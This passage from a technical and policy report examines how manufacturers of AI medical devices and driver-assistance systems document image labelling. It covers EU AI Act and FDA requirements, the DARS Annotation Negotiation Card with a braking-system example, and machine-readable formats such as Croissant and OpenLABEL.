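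The maker must also write the technical documentation described in Annex IV. For training data, this includes where the data came from, how the maker selected them and, where relevant, the labelling procedures. For test data, the Annex requires only their main characteristics. The maker should still document how it labelled the test images, because Article 10 applies to test data too and the device's score depends on those labels. Clearer wording would have prevented makers from reading the Annex as permission to leave this out.

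The table compares what the FDA recommends with what Annex IV names.

| Information | FDA application | FDA public summary | EU technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling instructions or procedures | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reference standard | Yes | Only in the optional model card | Not named |
| Annotators' qualifications | Yes | No | Not named |
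| Handling of disagreements | Yes | No | Not named |

The FDA's draft is more detailed than the AI Act but, unlike the Act, is not binding. A maker could satisfy the Act with a half-page description of its labelling procedures. A company that sells in both markets will probably write one detailed description for the FDA and reuse it in Europe.

In US and EU medical device law, "labelling" usually refers to packaging and instructions for use, so searching the rules for that word can mislead a reader who is looking for requirements on data annotation.

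### Written agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the maker of a high-risk system and the companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The article does not mention annotation by name, but labelling images for a device seems to count as a service.

If so, this is the closest either system comes to giving the maker a right to learn how its labels were produced. Such a right would have helped several of the interviewees in the Swedish studies. If an annotation company refused to describe its procedures, its customer could not write the documentation in Annex IV, and so could cite the law when requesting the description.

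The duty is limited because the two companies decide which information is necessary, and one of the Act's introductory recitals adds that suppliers need not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. A supplier might hand over its guideline but withhold its review logs, and the maker would have to show that it needs the logs. The duty also doesn't cover suppliers who release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, so a maker that trains on a free public collection of mammograms may have nobody to make an agreement with.

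### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies to the tumour software yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). High-risk systems embedded in regulated products now have until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year longer than under the original Act. Stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education have until 2 December 2027. The new dates apply to all the high-risk duties, including Articles 10 and 25, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

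The delay is partly meant to ensure that companies have the necessary standards before the high-risk rules take effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A harmonised standard translates the Act's general duties into specific steps. Once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The Commission has asked for standards on several subjects, including dataset quality.

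A dataset standard could answer some questions that Article 10 leaves open, such as how to measure label errors or report disagreement. Until a maker can rely on one, it has to justify its own choices to an assessor who has no agreed criteria either. Waiting for the standard would be a mistake, because a maker that plans to launch in late 2028 may order its labels in 2027, and it can't easily reconstruct the annotators' instructions and disagreements a year after they have finished.

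### Why the rules differ for cars, trains and aircraft

A carmaker can't rely on Article 25(4) in the same way, because the 2024 Act divided the EU's product laws into two groups. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in the first group, which includes medical devices. Road vehicles, railways and civil aviation are in the second, and each sector's own rules still govern them. When the Commission writes detailed rules on AI safety components for cars, for instance, it has to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data and documentation.

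The Commission does not have to take Article 25(4) into account. A pedestrian detector may thus eventually become subject to a version of Article 10 through vehicle law, but the carmaker would still have to negotiate access to its supplier's records without being able to rely on the Act. For now, the carmaker's main guide to managing data is ISO/PAS 8800, which is voluntary.

The boundary between the groups has been changing. The 2026 package also amended the EU's aviation safety regulation and, according to a European Parliament summary, narrows the definition of a "safety component". According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendments also clarify how the Act fits with sector-specific rules. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed moving medical devices into the second group, which would remove the direct duties in Articles 10 and 25 and leave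 the matter to medical device law. A maker should therefore check the current text rather than rely on a guide from 2024 or 2025.

### A specification for managing medical data

Makers in either market can also use IEC PAS 63621:2026, a specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission on managing data for AI-enabled medical devices. According to BSI, which publishes it in Britain, it covers six stages of managing data: requirements, planning, acquisition, development, provisioning and decommissioning.

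For the tumour software, the requirements stage would be the time to decide whether "probably benign" counts as a tumour. Annotation belongs to data development, which the specification treats as a repeating cycle of planning, improvement, verification and analysis. Repetition suits labels because medical practice changes. If radiologists revise their grading scale, labels that were right in 2026 may be wrong in 2029, and the maker has to find the affected images.

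The specification requires makers to define a data quality model, which sets out the characteristics they will use to judge their data. For example, a maker could choose accuracy and consistency, and measure consistency by how often radiologists agree. The specification has additional requirements for supervised learning. Its annexes contain examples of data cleaning and extracts from a Chinese national standard on datasets for medical AI.

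BSI describes the specification as deliberately high-level and refers readers to other standards for detailed measures, so it is unlikely to set a limit on wrong labels. Its main use may be in contracts, because it is also meant for outside data suppliers. A maker and an annotation company that both follow it would at least use the same names for the same steps. BSI has a commercial interest in recommending it. Following it would not give a maker the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised European standard.

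### Who should see what

A manufacturer can give the same information about labels to a regulator, the public or another company, but its reasons for secrecy are better in some cases than in others.

Withholding the annotation guideline from the regulator is the hardest kind of secrecy to defend. The FDA keeps trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of public summaries, and authorities under the AI Act must also protect such information. A maker therefore risks little by submitting its full guideline, and the regulator can't judge the test result properly without it.

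Publishing the guideline raises separate concerns. Specialists may have spent months on it, and a competitor could copy it for free. A supplier may have written parts of it and forbidden its customer to share them. If a rule turned out badly, lawyers might also use it against the maker; the companies behind the SMIRK braking system had similar worries about liability. Some secrecy also protects the test itself, as it did in a few of the imaging competitions.

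Doctors have to decide how far to trust the software. Suppose a hospital normally asks women with "probably benign" findings to return in six months. If the software's maker labelled those findings as pathology, the software will flag many of them, and the hospital may see many false alarms. A sentence in the public summary about how these findings were labelled would have warned the hospital. Youssef and colleagues also argue that outsiders need annotation instructions and ground-truth definitions to evaluate safety independently. The surgical experiment, in which a better guideline reduced severe errors, partly supports this argument.

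Makers may benefit from being more open. The FDA cites evidence that suitable information about a device more than doubled people's willingness to use it. But that willingness doesn't measure safety, and a well-designed page could make people trust a device with poor labels.

Makers can avoid much of the conflict by publishing facts about the labelling process and keeping the full guideline confidential. A summary could state that three breast radiologists labelled every test image independently, that all three agreed on 88% of them, that the majority decided the rest, and that "probably benign" counted as no tumour. A hospital would learn a good deal from this summary, and almost nothing in it would be useful to a competitor. If a hospital wants more detail, the maker could show it the guideline under a confidentiality agreement.

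Disclosure between companies is the least developed of the three. The FDA's draft lists what a maker should submit but gives the maker no power over an annotation company. Suppliers can send confidential information directly to the FDA in a "master file", which supports a customer's application without the customer seeing it. The supplier keeps its information confidential and the reviewer can read it, but the maker may need it too. If a hospital later reports that the software misses a certain kind of tumour, the maker has to find out whether the annotators had a rule about it, and the answer may be in a file that only the FDA and the supplier can open.

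## The Annotation Negotiation Card, a form for agreeing on labels in advance

A manufacturer can find out an annotation company's rules more easily if the two companies write them down together before labelling starts. In December 2025, Yi Peng and five colleagues in Sweden proposed two forms for this in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*. The companies record what they have agreed about a whole dataset on the Annotation Negotiation Card. They then use the Scenario-Based Annotation Specification template to turn the agreement into individual rules for annotators.

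The card adapts an earlier form from Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, a process proposed in *MLTEing Models* (2023). The process starts with a model's developers and its future users negotiating how good the model has to be. The earlier form has a field for the labelling method, but an entry can be as short as "Hand labeled by a single domain expert". Peng and colleagues think labels need their own form, partly because companies often leave classes and rare cases undefined.

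### The six fields of the card

Peng and colleagues fill in the card for an emergency braking system in dense city traffic. In their example, a carmaker orders the perception software from a tier 1 supplier, whose data team buys labels from an annotation company. The example is simplified and borrows details from the SMIRK safety case by Borg and colleagues, although SMIRK brakes only on a rural road.

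The card starts with the system and model objectives, which explain what the labels are for. In the example, missing any road user within 50 metres is a safety failure. The model also has to distinguish pedestrians from riders, because riders move faster and the car has to brake earlier for them. An annotator who reads this can work out that leaving a half-hidden person unlabelled is much worse than drawing a loose box.

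The next field covers the operating context and the representation plan, which sets quotas for what the images must show. At least 10% of road users must be wheelchair users, 15% e-scooter users and 5% children. At least 10% of the street scenes must include glass shopfronts, and at least 5% of road users must be more than half hidden.

Under ethical and legal constraints, the companies agree to blur faces and licence plates before annotators receive the images. Annotators must also flag sensitive scenes such as accidents, which stay out of the dataset. These measures protect privacy, but a safety engineer should ask how many images are excluded, because the moments around a collision are especially useful for testing a braking system.

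The field for tools, taxonomy and hand-off contains the class definitions. A pedestrian is any live person on foot, including someone pushing a bike or scooter. A rider is anyone on a bike, e-scooter or skateboard. Wheelchair users count as riders but get an extra "wheelchair" attribute because they usually move more slowly. With these definitions, annotators would have known how to label the pedestrian on a scooter before anyone drew a box. Each week, the annotation company delivers 1,000 images in OpenLABEL, a standard label format.

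Reviewers check 10% of each delivery to assure quality and give feedback. The data team rejects a batch unless the annotators have labelled more than 99% of road users, and it expects more than 95% precision in telling pedestrians from riders. Annotators flag unclear images, which engineers discuss with the annotation company in a weekly video call.

The quotas make this check much more effective. Suppose the 100 checked images show 500 road users, 50 of them in wheelchairs. If annotators labelled none of the wheelchair users, 10% of the road users would be unlabelled and the batch would fail. A random sample of ordinary street scenes might not contain any wheelchair users. The check is fairly strict, since a batch with 2% of road users unlabelled would pass only about 3% of the time. But a test set with these quotas doesn't show how often the system would fail on a real street, where wheelchair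 users are much rarer. To estimate that, the developer has to weight each group's results by how common the group is on real streets.

The last field determines who controls the guideline. In the example, the head of the data team owns the card and the rules, and nobody may change either without that person's approval. Every batch carries the version numbers of both, and all annotators must retrain after a major new version. In the scooter example, the supervisor who changed a rule by chat message would have broken this agreement, though a busy supervisor might have done it anyway. The owner works for the supplier, so the carmaker still has to make sure it receives every new version.

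### From the card to individual rules

The template turns each agreement into a sentence of the form "When <stimulus>, in <context>, the annotator shall <action>, with <constraint>". Software architects have long described requirements in a similar way, and *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) applied the idea to tests of machine-learning models. Each rule also has an ID, a scenario type, a link back to the card, a reason, an acceptance criterion and an example picture.

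Standard scenarios cover common situations. If something hides the lower half of a pedestrian, for example, the annotator draws a box around the whole estimated body, including where the feet would touch the ground. The reason given is that the software needs this contact point to predict the person's path. The same box would be wrong under Waymo's rule, which covers only visible parts.

Peng and colleagues suggest an intersection over union of 0.95 with the ground truth as an acceptance criterion for a half-hidden pedestrian. This criterion would be hard to apply because nobody can see where the hidden feet are. A reviewer would have to make a second estimate, and to meet the criterion for a pedestrian 100 pixels tall, the two boxes could differ in height by at most about five pixels.

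Edge cases are rare but valid, such as a wheelchair user who counts as a rider but moves slowly. Exceptions are images that annotators should flag instead of labelling as usual. Examples include an image that is too blurry, one that shows an unblurred face, and one of a person walking along a rural road, which is outside this system's ODD.

### A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window

Suppose a car's camera records a woman's reflection in a shop window across the street from her. If annotators draw boxes around such reflections, the detector learns to report people in shop windows, and the car may brake for a person who isn't there. If the test labels contain the same mistake, those false detections will count as correct.

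Peng and colleagues' rule is that annotators should ignore an object on a reflective surface if it has no corresponding physical object in the 3D space. This wording could confuse people, because every reflection comes from a real object, in this case the woman across the street. Having no "corresponding physical object" presumably means that nobody is standing where the reflection appears to be.

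The card's acceptance criterion is that a random check finds no false positives on reflective surfaces. If 100 of the week's 1,000 images show shopfronts, a 10% check will include about ten of them. If reviewers find no false positives in those ten, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of shopfront images contain a false positive.

The link to a safety requirement is also weak. The rule refers back to the representation plan, and the card's objectives mention reflections but set no limit on false braking. The two tables below illustrate how to fill these gaps. They are based on the published rule, but the numbers and version details are invented.

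| Card field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| System and model objectives | Safety requirement 1: detect every road user within 50 metres. Safety requirement 2: brake without reason at most once in 100,000 km, because a car behind may crash into ours |
| Operating context and representation plan | City streets by day and night, with shop windows in at least 100 of the 1,000 images in each batch |
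| Ethical and legal constraints | The supplier blurs all faces before delivery, including reflected ones |
| Tools, taxonomy and hand-off | Reflections, mannequins and posters are not pedestrians. Annotators can see the lidar points and the frames before and after each image |
| Quality assurance and feedback | Reviewers check every image with a shop window, and annotators flag any figure they are unsure about |
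| Control of the guideline | The head of the data team approved version 1.2, which applies from batch 14 |

| Template field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| ID and type | Reflection-1, edge case |
| Link back | Safety requirement 2 on the card |
| Stimulus | A person appears in a window, but nobody is standing at that position |
| Context | Any city street |
| Action | Leave the reflection unlabelled |
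| Constraint | Label real people in front of the glass or behind it as usual |
| Reason | A detector that learns to report reflections may make the car brake for nobody |
| Acceptance criterion | Among all images with shop windows in a batch, at most one labelled reflection and no unlabelled person within 50 metres |
| Example picture | A woman with a box around her, and her reflection with a red cross over it |

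The constraint exists because an annotator in a hurry may mistake a real person beside a window for a reflection and leave them unlabeled. That could cause the system to miss a pedestrian, which is usually worse than braking unnecessarily. Reviewers who looked only for boxes on glass would not notice the missing label. Checking all 100 images at two minutes each would take a little over three hours a week.

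Because this rule leaves reflections unlabelled, nobody can tell later whether an annotator recognised a reflection or never saw it. A buyer could instead ask annotators to mark reflections as a separate class, which would cost more but would let the developer count how often the detector mistakes a reflection for a person.

### Which errors the forms might reduce

Peng and colleagues evaluated their proposal by working through the braking example and by comparing the forms with the 18 types of annotation error from the car-industry interviews. For every type, they found a part of the card or template that addresses at least one of its causes. The table gives some examples.

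| Error type | What they expect to reduce it |
|---|---|
| Selection bias | Quotas in the representation plan |
| Sensors out of step | Timing and calibration requirements on the card |
| Missing attributes | Rules that link, for example, a wheelchair to a required attribute |
| Wrong classes and bounding-box errors | Measurable constraints and exception rules in the template |
| Disagreement between annotators | Separate rules for each situation, instead of long instructions |
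| Annotators who do not know the purpose | The objectives on the card |

The card addresses 29 of the 44 causes and the template 18, with some overlap. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors come from poor agreement between the parties rather than from poor labelling. The interviews support that view, but the count adds little evidence, because a cause that rarely matters counts as much as one that causes half of all label faults.

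Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the forms can't stop annotators from getting tired or trusting their tools too much. They also list missing audit logs as a cause of privacy errors, but their mapping has no remedy for this, and a safety case needs those logs too.

Neither part of the evaluation measured whether labels improved. The mapping shows that the forms have a place for each subject, but not that people would fill them in well or follow what was agreed. Peng and colleagues warn that their own bias may have influenced the mapping. Two of them, Saeeda and Knauss, also helped write the list of errors. The example picture has the best experimental support, since guidelines with pictures reduced severe errors in the surgical experiment.

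Peng and colleagues planned workshops with experts, followed by trials in active annotation projects. They report positive but informal feedback from their partners in the car industry. The FAMER project's list of publications ends with the DARS paper and includes no trial of the card. FAMER seemed a good place for one, because it had Volvo Cars, Kognic and Zenseact define annotation needs, create labelled data and check it against the goals for the whole system. The project was due to end in August 2026, according to *FAMER* (2023), a page by its funder, the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova.

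A basic trial would be simple. One group of annotators could label 1,000 images under a company's usual guideline while another labelled the same images under DARS. The company would then compare the two groups' label faults and hours worked, including time spent on the forms.

### Whether the forms are worth the time

The forms could take a lot of time. If a project needs 300 rules and people spend 20 minutes writing and agreeing on each, the forms will take 100 hours before anyone labels an image. Peng and colleagues don't estimate how long the forms take, but they plan to develop software for creating and managing them. They also expect the main objectives to stay the same from one card to the next, so later cards should take less work.

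The interviews by Saeeda and colleagues suggest that skipping planning often creates more work for companies later. A research engineer at a tier 1 supplier said, "Saved annotation days cost us months in model debugging." A researcher at another supplier wanted more structured templates so that teams wouldn't have to create new guidelines for every project. These are memories of projects that went wrong, so they probably overstate what an average project would save by planning.

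Annotators also need time to read the rules. Peng and colleagues argue that separate rules are easier to follow than long, contradictory instructions, which is probably true of any single rule. But 300 rules, each with a reason, a criterion and a picture, could easily fill more than the 140 pages that one annotation company found too long. Someone would then write a shorter version for the annotators, and the data team would have to check that it still matched the agreement.

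An earlier Swedish project had a similar problem. In *Safety-driven data labelling platform to enable safe and responsible AI*, Yu, Scheidegger and Bakker (2021) derived annotation guidelines from crash tests and accident data. They had software produce the labels because they considered manual labelling so slow and expensive that detailed safety guidelines were hard to follow.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

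Some cases will be missing however many rules the companies write. A quality expert with 18 years' experience told Saeeda and colleagues that "Edge cases defy standardisation", because every attempt to define them uncovers more exceptions. In the braking example, one rule covers wheelchair users in cities and another covers people on foot on rural roads, but no published rule covers wheelchair users on rural roads. Peng and colleagues present these rules only as samples and expect a real specification to have many more.

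The feedback process is meant to handle unforeseen cases. If annotators flag 3% of a weekly batch of 1,000 images, the engineers have 30 to discuss, or two minutes for each in an hour-long call. They can then add a rule and issue a new version. But annotators flag only what they recognise as unclear, and someone who is sure that a scooter rider is a pedestrian won't ask. Some of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees also said that annotators skip edge cases to meet their quotas. A buyer who wants these cases flagged should therefore pay for the time that flagging takes.

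A company can find some of the gaps before the main work begins. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a small labelling trial, which reveals unclear definitions and disputed boundaries while they are still easy to fix. Accident records can help too. Yu and colleagues used them, along with crash-test programmes, to choose 164 test drives, including near-collisions at city crossings and head-on encounters on rural roads. Using these sources is more systematic than asking people in a meeting to think of rare cases. But accident records mostly cover the mistakes of human drivers, so they are likely to miss errors that people seldom make, such as braking for a reflection.

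### Whether annotators followed the rules

A signed card and a version number on every batch show which rules the annotators were supposed to follow, but not whether they followed them. Peng and colleagues address this with the acceptance criteria and the weekly check, so the evidence for a safety case would come mainly from the results of those checks.

Neither form has a field for these results, so the companies would have to record them separately for each rule and batch, including failures. Suppose reviewers find three labelled reflections in batch 20, and the annotation company corrects them so that the batch passes on the second attempt. If the supplier reports only the final result, the carmaker won't learn that annotators had trouble with the rule, and won't know to ask for better example pictures or a closer check of the next batch.

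## Machine-readable records that carry annotation information between organisations

A machine-readable record puts each fact in a field with a fixed name, so software can find it in any supplier's file and report if it is missing. If each supplier instead kept its check results, guideline versions and training records in a spreadsheet of its own design, a carmaker with ten suppliers would have ten layouts to read and could easily overlook that one supplier left out the guideline version.

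Machine-readable annotation records grew out of forms that people fill in by hand. In 2018, researchers proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. These forms contain questions about why and how someone made a dataset, including how they labelled it. CrowdWorkSheets followed in 2022 and has more detailed questions about annotators, such as how the developer chose them, whether they could contact anyone for help and what the developer paid them, which Bauchwitz and Cummings found can affect labels. The answers on both forms are ordinary prose, so someone has to read every form.

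### What Croissant can hold

Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets, developed by the industry consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file lists the dataset's files, explains how to load them and gives facts such as the licence, but it normally doesn't contain the images. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines version 1.1, published in January 2026. Most of the annotation facts belong in a separate responsible-AI extension, which, according to *Croissant* (2024), builds on datasheets and a similar format called Data Cards.

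MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines six fields for labelling in version 1.0 of the extension. The example below uses all six for an imaginary traffic-sign dataset and leaves out the licence, file list and other parts that every Croissant record needs.

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "Example traffic signs",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "rai:dataAnnotationProtocol": "Guideline 3.2. Boxes contain the whole sign, including hidden parts. Boards that road workers hold up count as stop signs.",
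  "rai:dataAnnotationPlatform": ["Supplier's own tool, version 8"],
  "rai:annotationsPerItem": "Test images: 2. Training images: 1.",
  "rai:annotatorDemographics": ["24 employees, all with a driving licence"],
  "rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis": ["Annotators disagreed on 0.2% of test images. A third person decided."],
  "rai:machineAnnotationTools": ["SignFinder 4 proposed boxes for training images only"]
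}
```

A safety engineer can learn from these few lines that the problematic boards from the stop-sign example count as signs here, and that the test annotators worked without software-generated proposals, which they might have accepted too easily.

All six fields hold free text, however. A simple program can check that the protocol field isn't empty, but not that it includes a guideline version. A language model could find the version, but only if the supplier wrote it down, which the format doesn't require.

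The extension also names the annotation platform field inconsistently, as `rai:dataAnnotationPlatform` in its main table and `rai:annotationPlatform` in its overview. If a supplier copies the name from the overview, software that looks for the name in the table will report that the platform is missing.

### Facts about individual labels

A single statement about the whole dataset can't show which labels followed which version of the guideline. Croissant 1.1 can attach provenance (where something came from and who made it) to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value. The specification's example links every label to its annotator's ID, age and gender. A supplier with a small team might prefer to give only the ID, because the other details could identify someone.

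A supplier could record guideline versions in the same way, by adding a column to its label file:

| Image | Label | Annotator | Guideline version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Stop sign | A12 | 3.1 |
| 0418 | None | A07 | 3.1 |
| 0419 | Stop sign | A12 | 3.2 |

If version 3.2 added the road workers' boards, the developer would have to recheck images 0417 and 0418, but not 0419. The row for image 0418 is essential because an image without labels would have no guideline version if the file had rows only for labels, and that image may be the one with the missing sign.

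Croissant has no standard name for this column. Suppliers can use terms from any outside vocabulary, but the specification leaves the recipient to interpret them. One supplier might call the column "guideline" and another "spec_rev", which brings back the problem of the ten spreadsheets. The companies could agree on names when they fill in the Annotation Negotiation Card. They should also record which version of Croissant they used, because MLCommons calls the format's features for labels and boxes experimental.

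### How much dataset creators report

MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but this is little evidence of how well their annotation is documented, because hosting platforms generate the basic fields automatically and leave the responsible-AI fields to the datasets' creators. Even the basic fields can be incomplete. *Croissant Baker* (2026), which presents a tool for generating Croissant files, compared records for seven datasets on Hugging Face and Kaggle. Hugging Face gave a placeholder instead of a checksum for each file, and neither platform filled in the licence or version automatically.

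The best figures on annotation come from papers about datasets rather than from Croissant files. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 602 papers for the information that belongs in each field. People then checked its answers for 102 of them. The table shows the share of papers that contained the information.

| Information | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read only by the model |
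|---|---|---|
| Annotation protocol | 93% | 85% |
| Machine annotation tools | 72% | 79% |
| Analysis of the annotations | 67% | 43% |
| Labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Annotator characteristics | 43% | 30% |
| Annotation platform | 34% | 34% |

Some of the gaps are legitimate, since a dataset labelled entirely by software has no annotators to describe. But most of the papers describe popular datasets, which are probably better documented than average. The checkers also saw the model's answers first and may have accepted some of its mistakes.

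A paper can describe its method in a paragraph without including the guideline, so the 93% for the protocol is less reassuring than it looks. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers explained how annotators were recruited for 90% of the tasks, but released the guideline for only 34% and mentioned training for 19%. The guideline and the training are among the things a safety engineer would most want to know about. Here too, an AI model extracted the data, and it matched the agreed answers about as often as two people matched each other.

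Documentation in public repositories isn't much better. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 datasets in four repositories and found very few whose documentation was more than half complete. None of these studies covers the private records of annotation companies, which may be more complete.

Requiring more complete records is one way to get them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS now rejects some dataset papers whose records are incomplete. Its track chairs explain in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission in 2026 had to include responsible-AI metadata. Authors must describe their labelling scheme, instructions, quality control and, where available, inter-annotator agreement. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* also prompts them for crowdworkers' pay,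 which the six labelling fields don't cover.

However, NeurIPS puts the annotation facts under a general provenance field, so software has to check two places for the instructions. A requirement also may not improve the content. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate improvement in reporting after language-processing conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. Reporting had already been getting better, and it then improved more slowly. Other things changed at the same time, so this doesn't prove that the checklist failed.

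### OpenLABEL, ISO/IEC 5259 and NIST's draft

ASAM OpenLABEL standardises the labels themselves. ASAM, a standards association that grew out of the car industry, published version 1.0.0 in November 2021. An OpenLABEL file might show that object 12 is a stop sign, that it appears in frames 40 to 65, and where its box is in each frame. A carmaker can load labels from different suppliers without writing a new converter for each one. The file can also name the annotator, but it mainly describes what is in the scene.

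A shared format prevents some serious mistakes. Suppose a file describes a box with the numbers 200, 150, 40 and 40, where the first two give the box's centre and the last two its width and height in pixels. Software that takes the first two for the top left corner will draw the box 20 pixels too far right and 20 pixels too low. The intersection over union of the two boxes is only about 0.14. Croissant can prevent this too, because its records can specify how to read the four numbers. But neither format requires the supplier to state whether the box includes the part of a sign hidden behind a van.

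ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. ISO and IEC published the first four parts in 2024 and the fifth in 2025. The five parts cover terminology, quality measures, management requirements, processes (including labelling) and governance. The series applies to an organisation's practices, whereas Croissant and OpenLABEL apply to files. A supplier that follows the standards should have an orderly way to settle disagreements between annotators, but its customer would still have to ask about specific decisions, such as how to label scooters.

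The US standards agency NIST is developing templates for documenting datasets and models. It published an *Extended Outline* in 2025 and a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* by Amironesei and Dunietz, in July 2026. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September and describes the next revision as "possibly final". It plans to submit the result to the US committee that works with ISO and IEC on AI. If both accept it as a project, it could become the basis of an international standard.

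The draft's default profile for datasets recommends information about annotation and annotators, and makes quality control and a signed list of files optional. A developer could leave out all four and still claim to follow the profile. But the draft lets anyone write a stricter profile with extra fields, so carmakers could write one that requires the guideline version for each label and the error rate for each class. They would have to adapt that profile for confidential exchanges, because NIST designed the templates for public documentation.

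### What a signature proves

A carmaker also needs to know that nobody has changed the labels or the record since the supplier sent them. The supplier can provide this assurance with a digital signature:

1. Software calculates a hash for every file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does.
2. The supplier lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key.
3. The carmaker recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the supplier's public key.

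If someone moves a single box after signing, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches. The checksums in a Croissant record are also hashes, but without a signature they offer less protection, because anyone who can edit both the labels and the record can replace the checksum.

Software should also check that the checksums are plausible. The Croissant specification's opening example has 32-character values in SHA-256 fields, although SHA-256 hashes are normally written with 64 characters. The mistake is harmless in an example, but if a supplier made it in a real record, the carmaker would be unable to verify the file.

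A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed these exact files, but not that the labels are right. If annotators did not label any stop sign held by a road worker, and the supplier signed a statement that all stop signs have labels, the signature would still be valid. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) makes the same distinction for software and hardware. A signed record can establish how a product was built, but it does not by itself prove that the product meets its requirements or is safe.

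MLCommons describes Croissant's provenance features as an audit trail that helps users verify data quality. These features can help an auditor find out who labelled an image and when, but the auditor still has to look at the image to check the label.

Koch also recommends tying evidence to the exact version it concerns, which is useful for labels. Suppose reviewers find no faults in 3,000 labels from version 2.0 of a dataset, and the supplier then adds 10,000 images to make version 2.1. The review result is still genuine, but it doesn't cover the new images. If the result includes the hash of version 2.0, software can warn the carmaker when someone cites the result for version 2.1.

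### Safety facts without a field of their own

Croissant is a general format and has no dedicated fields for some facts a safety case needs. A supplier can add most of them, but only as free text or in extra fields agreed with the customer.

| Fact | Nearest place in Croissant |
|---|---|
| Error rate for each safety-relevant class, with the sample size | A statistic attached to the label column |
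| Guideline version behind each label or empty image | An extra column |
| Decisions on unclear cases, including those made in chat messages | The protocol text |
| What reviewers could see and what they changed | A description of the review under provenance |
| Safety requirement behind each labelling rule | A term from an outside vocabulary |

The error rate for each class matters because an overall rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sign labels are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If 20 of those errors are among the 200 stop signs, the rate for stop signs is 10%. A carmaker that received only the overall figure might accept the dataset for a system that has to stop at junctions.

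The supplier should also record the rules its reviewers used to count errors, so that a carmaker whose cars drive through roadworks can tell whether the error rate covers road workers' boards.

### Sharing what a supplier will not publish

A supplier may refuse to publish its guideline or review logs, and may not want to send copies even to a carmaker that is its customer. The two companies can still agree on ways for the carmaker to get some of the information.

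The contract is the best place to start, because a carmaker has fewer legal rights to these records than EU law will give makers of medical devices. The contract can require certain fields with every delivery, notice of each change to the guideline, and logs that the supplier keeps for as long as the cars are on the road. It should extend the same duties to subcontractors. But a contract covers only what its drafters thought to include, and it doesn't guarantee that the records are true. Penalties can even make the records less reliable, because a supplier that has to pay for every labelling fault it reports has a reason to look less hard for faults. A carmaker would do better to pay for the extra checks and penalise only the faults that the supplier knowingly concealed.

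An on-site audit lets the carmaker's staff read the guideline and logs without taking copies. They will probably learn more if they choose what to look at, for example by picking 100 images at random when they arrive and asking for the full history of each, including annotators' questions and reviewers' changes. If something went wrong with 1% of all images, this sample has a 63% chance of including at least one affected image. The auditors can't see decisions that nobody logged or changes that happen after they leave. The safety case may also have to rely on their notes, which another assessor can't compare with the originals.

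An independent assessor can examine everything and give the carmaker only the conclusions. This suits a supplier whose customers compete with each other. The carmaker doesn't see the wording of the rules, so it depends on the assessor to ask the right questions. An assessor who checks only whether the supplier keeps its guideline up to date may never ask how annotators should label scooters. The carmaker could give the assessor 20 pictures of unusual road users and ask how the guideline requires annotators to label each one. This would reveal the rules for those 20 cases but not for any that the carmaker failed to think of. If the supplier pays the assessor, the carmaker should also ask who chose what to examine.

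A supplier can also send every customer a short signed summary and show the full guideline on request. If the summary includes the guideline's hash, investigators can check after a car hits a scooter rider that the guideline they receive is the one hashed for the summary, although not that annotators followed it. But a carmaker has little reason to request the guideline if the summary doesn't mention scooters. The supplier might also lose the file or go out of business, so a third party should hold a copy.
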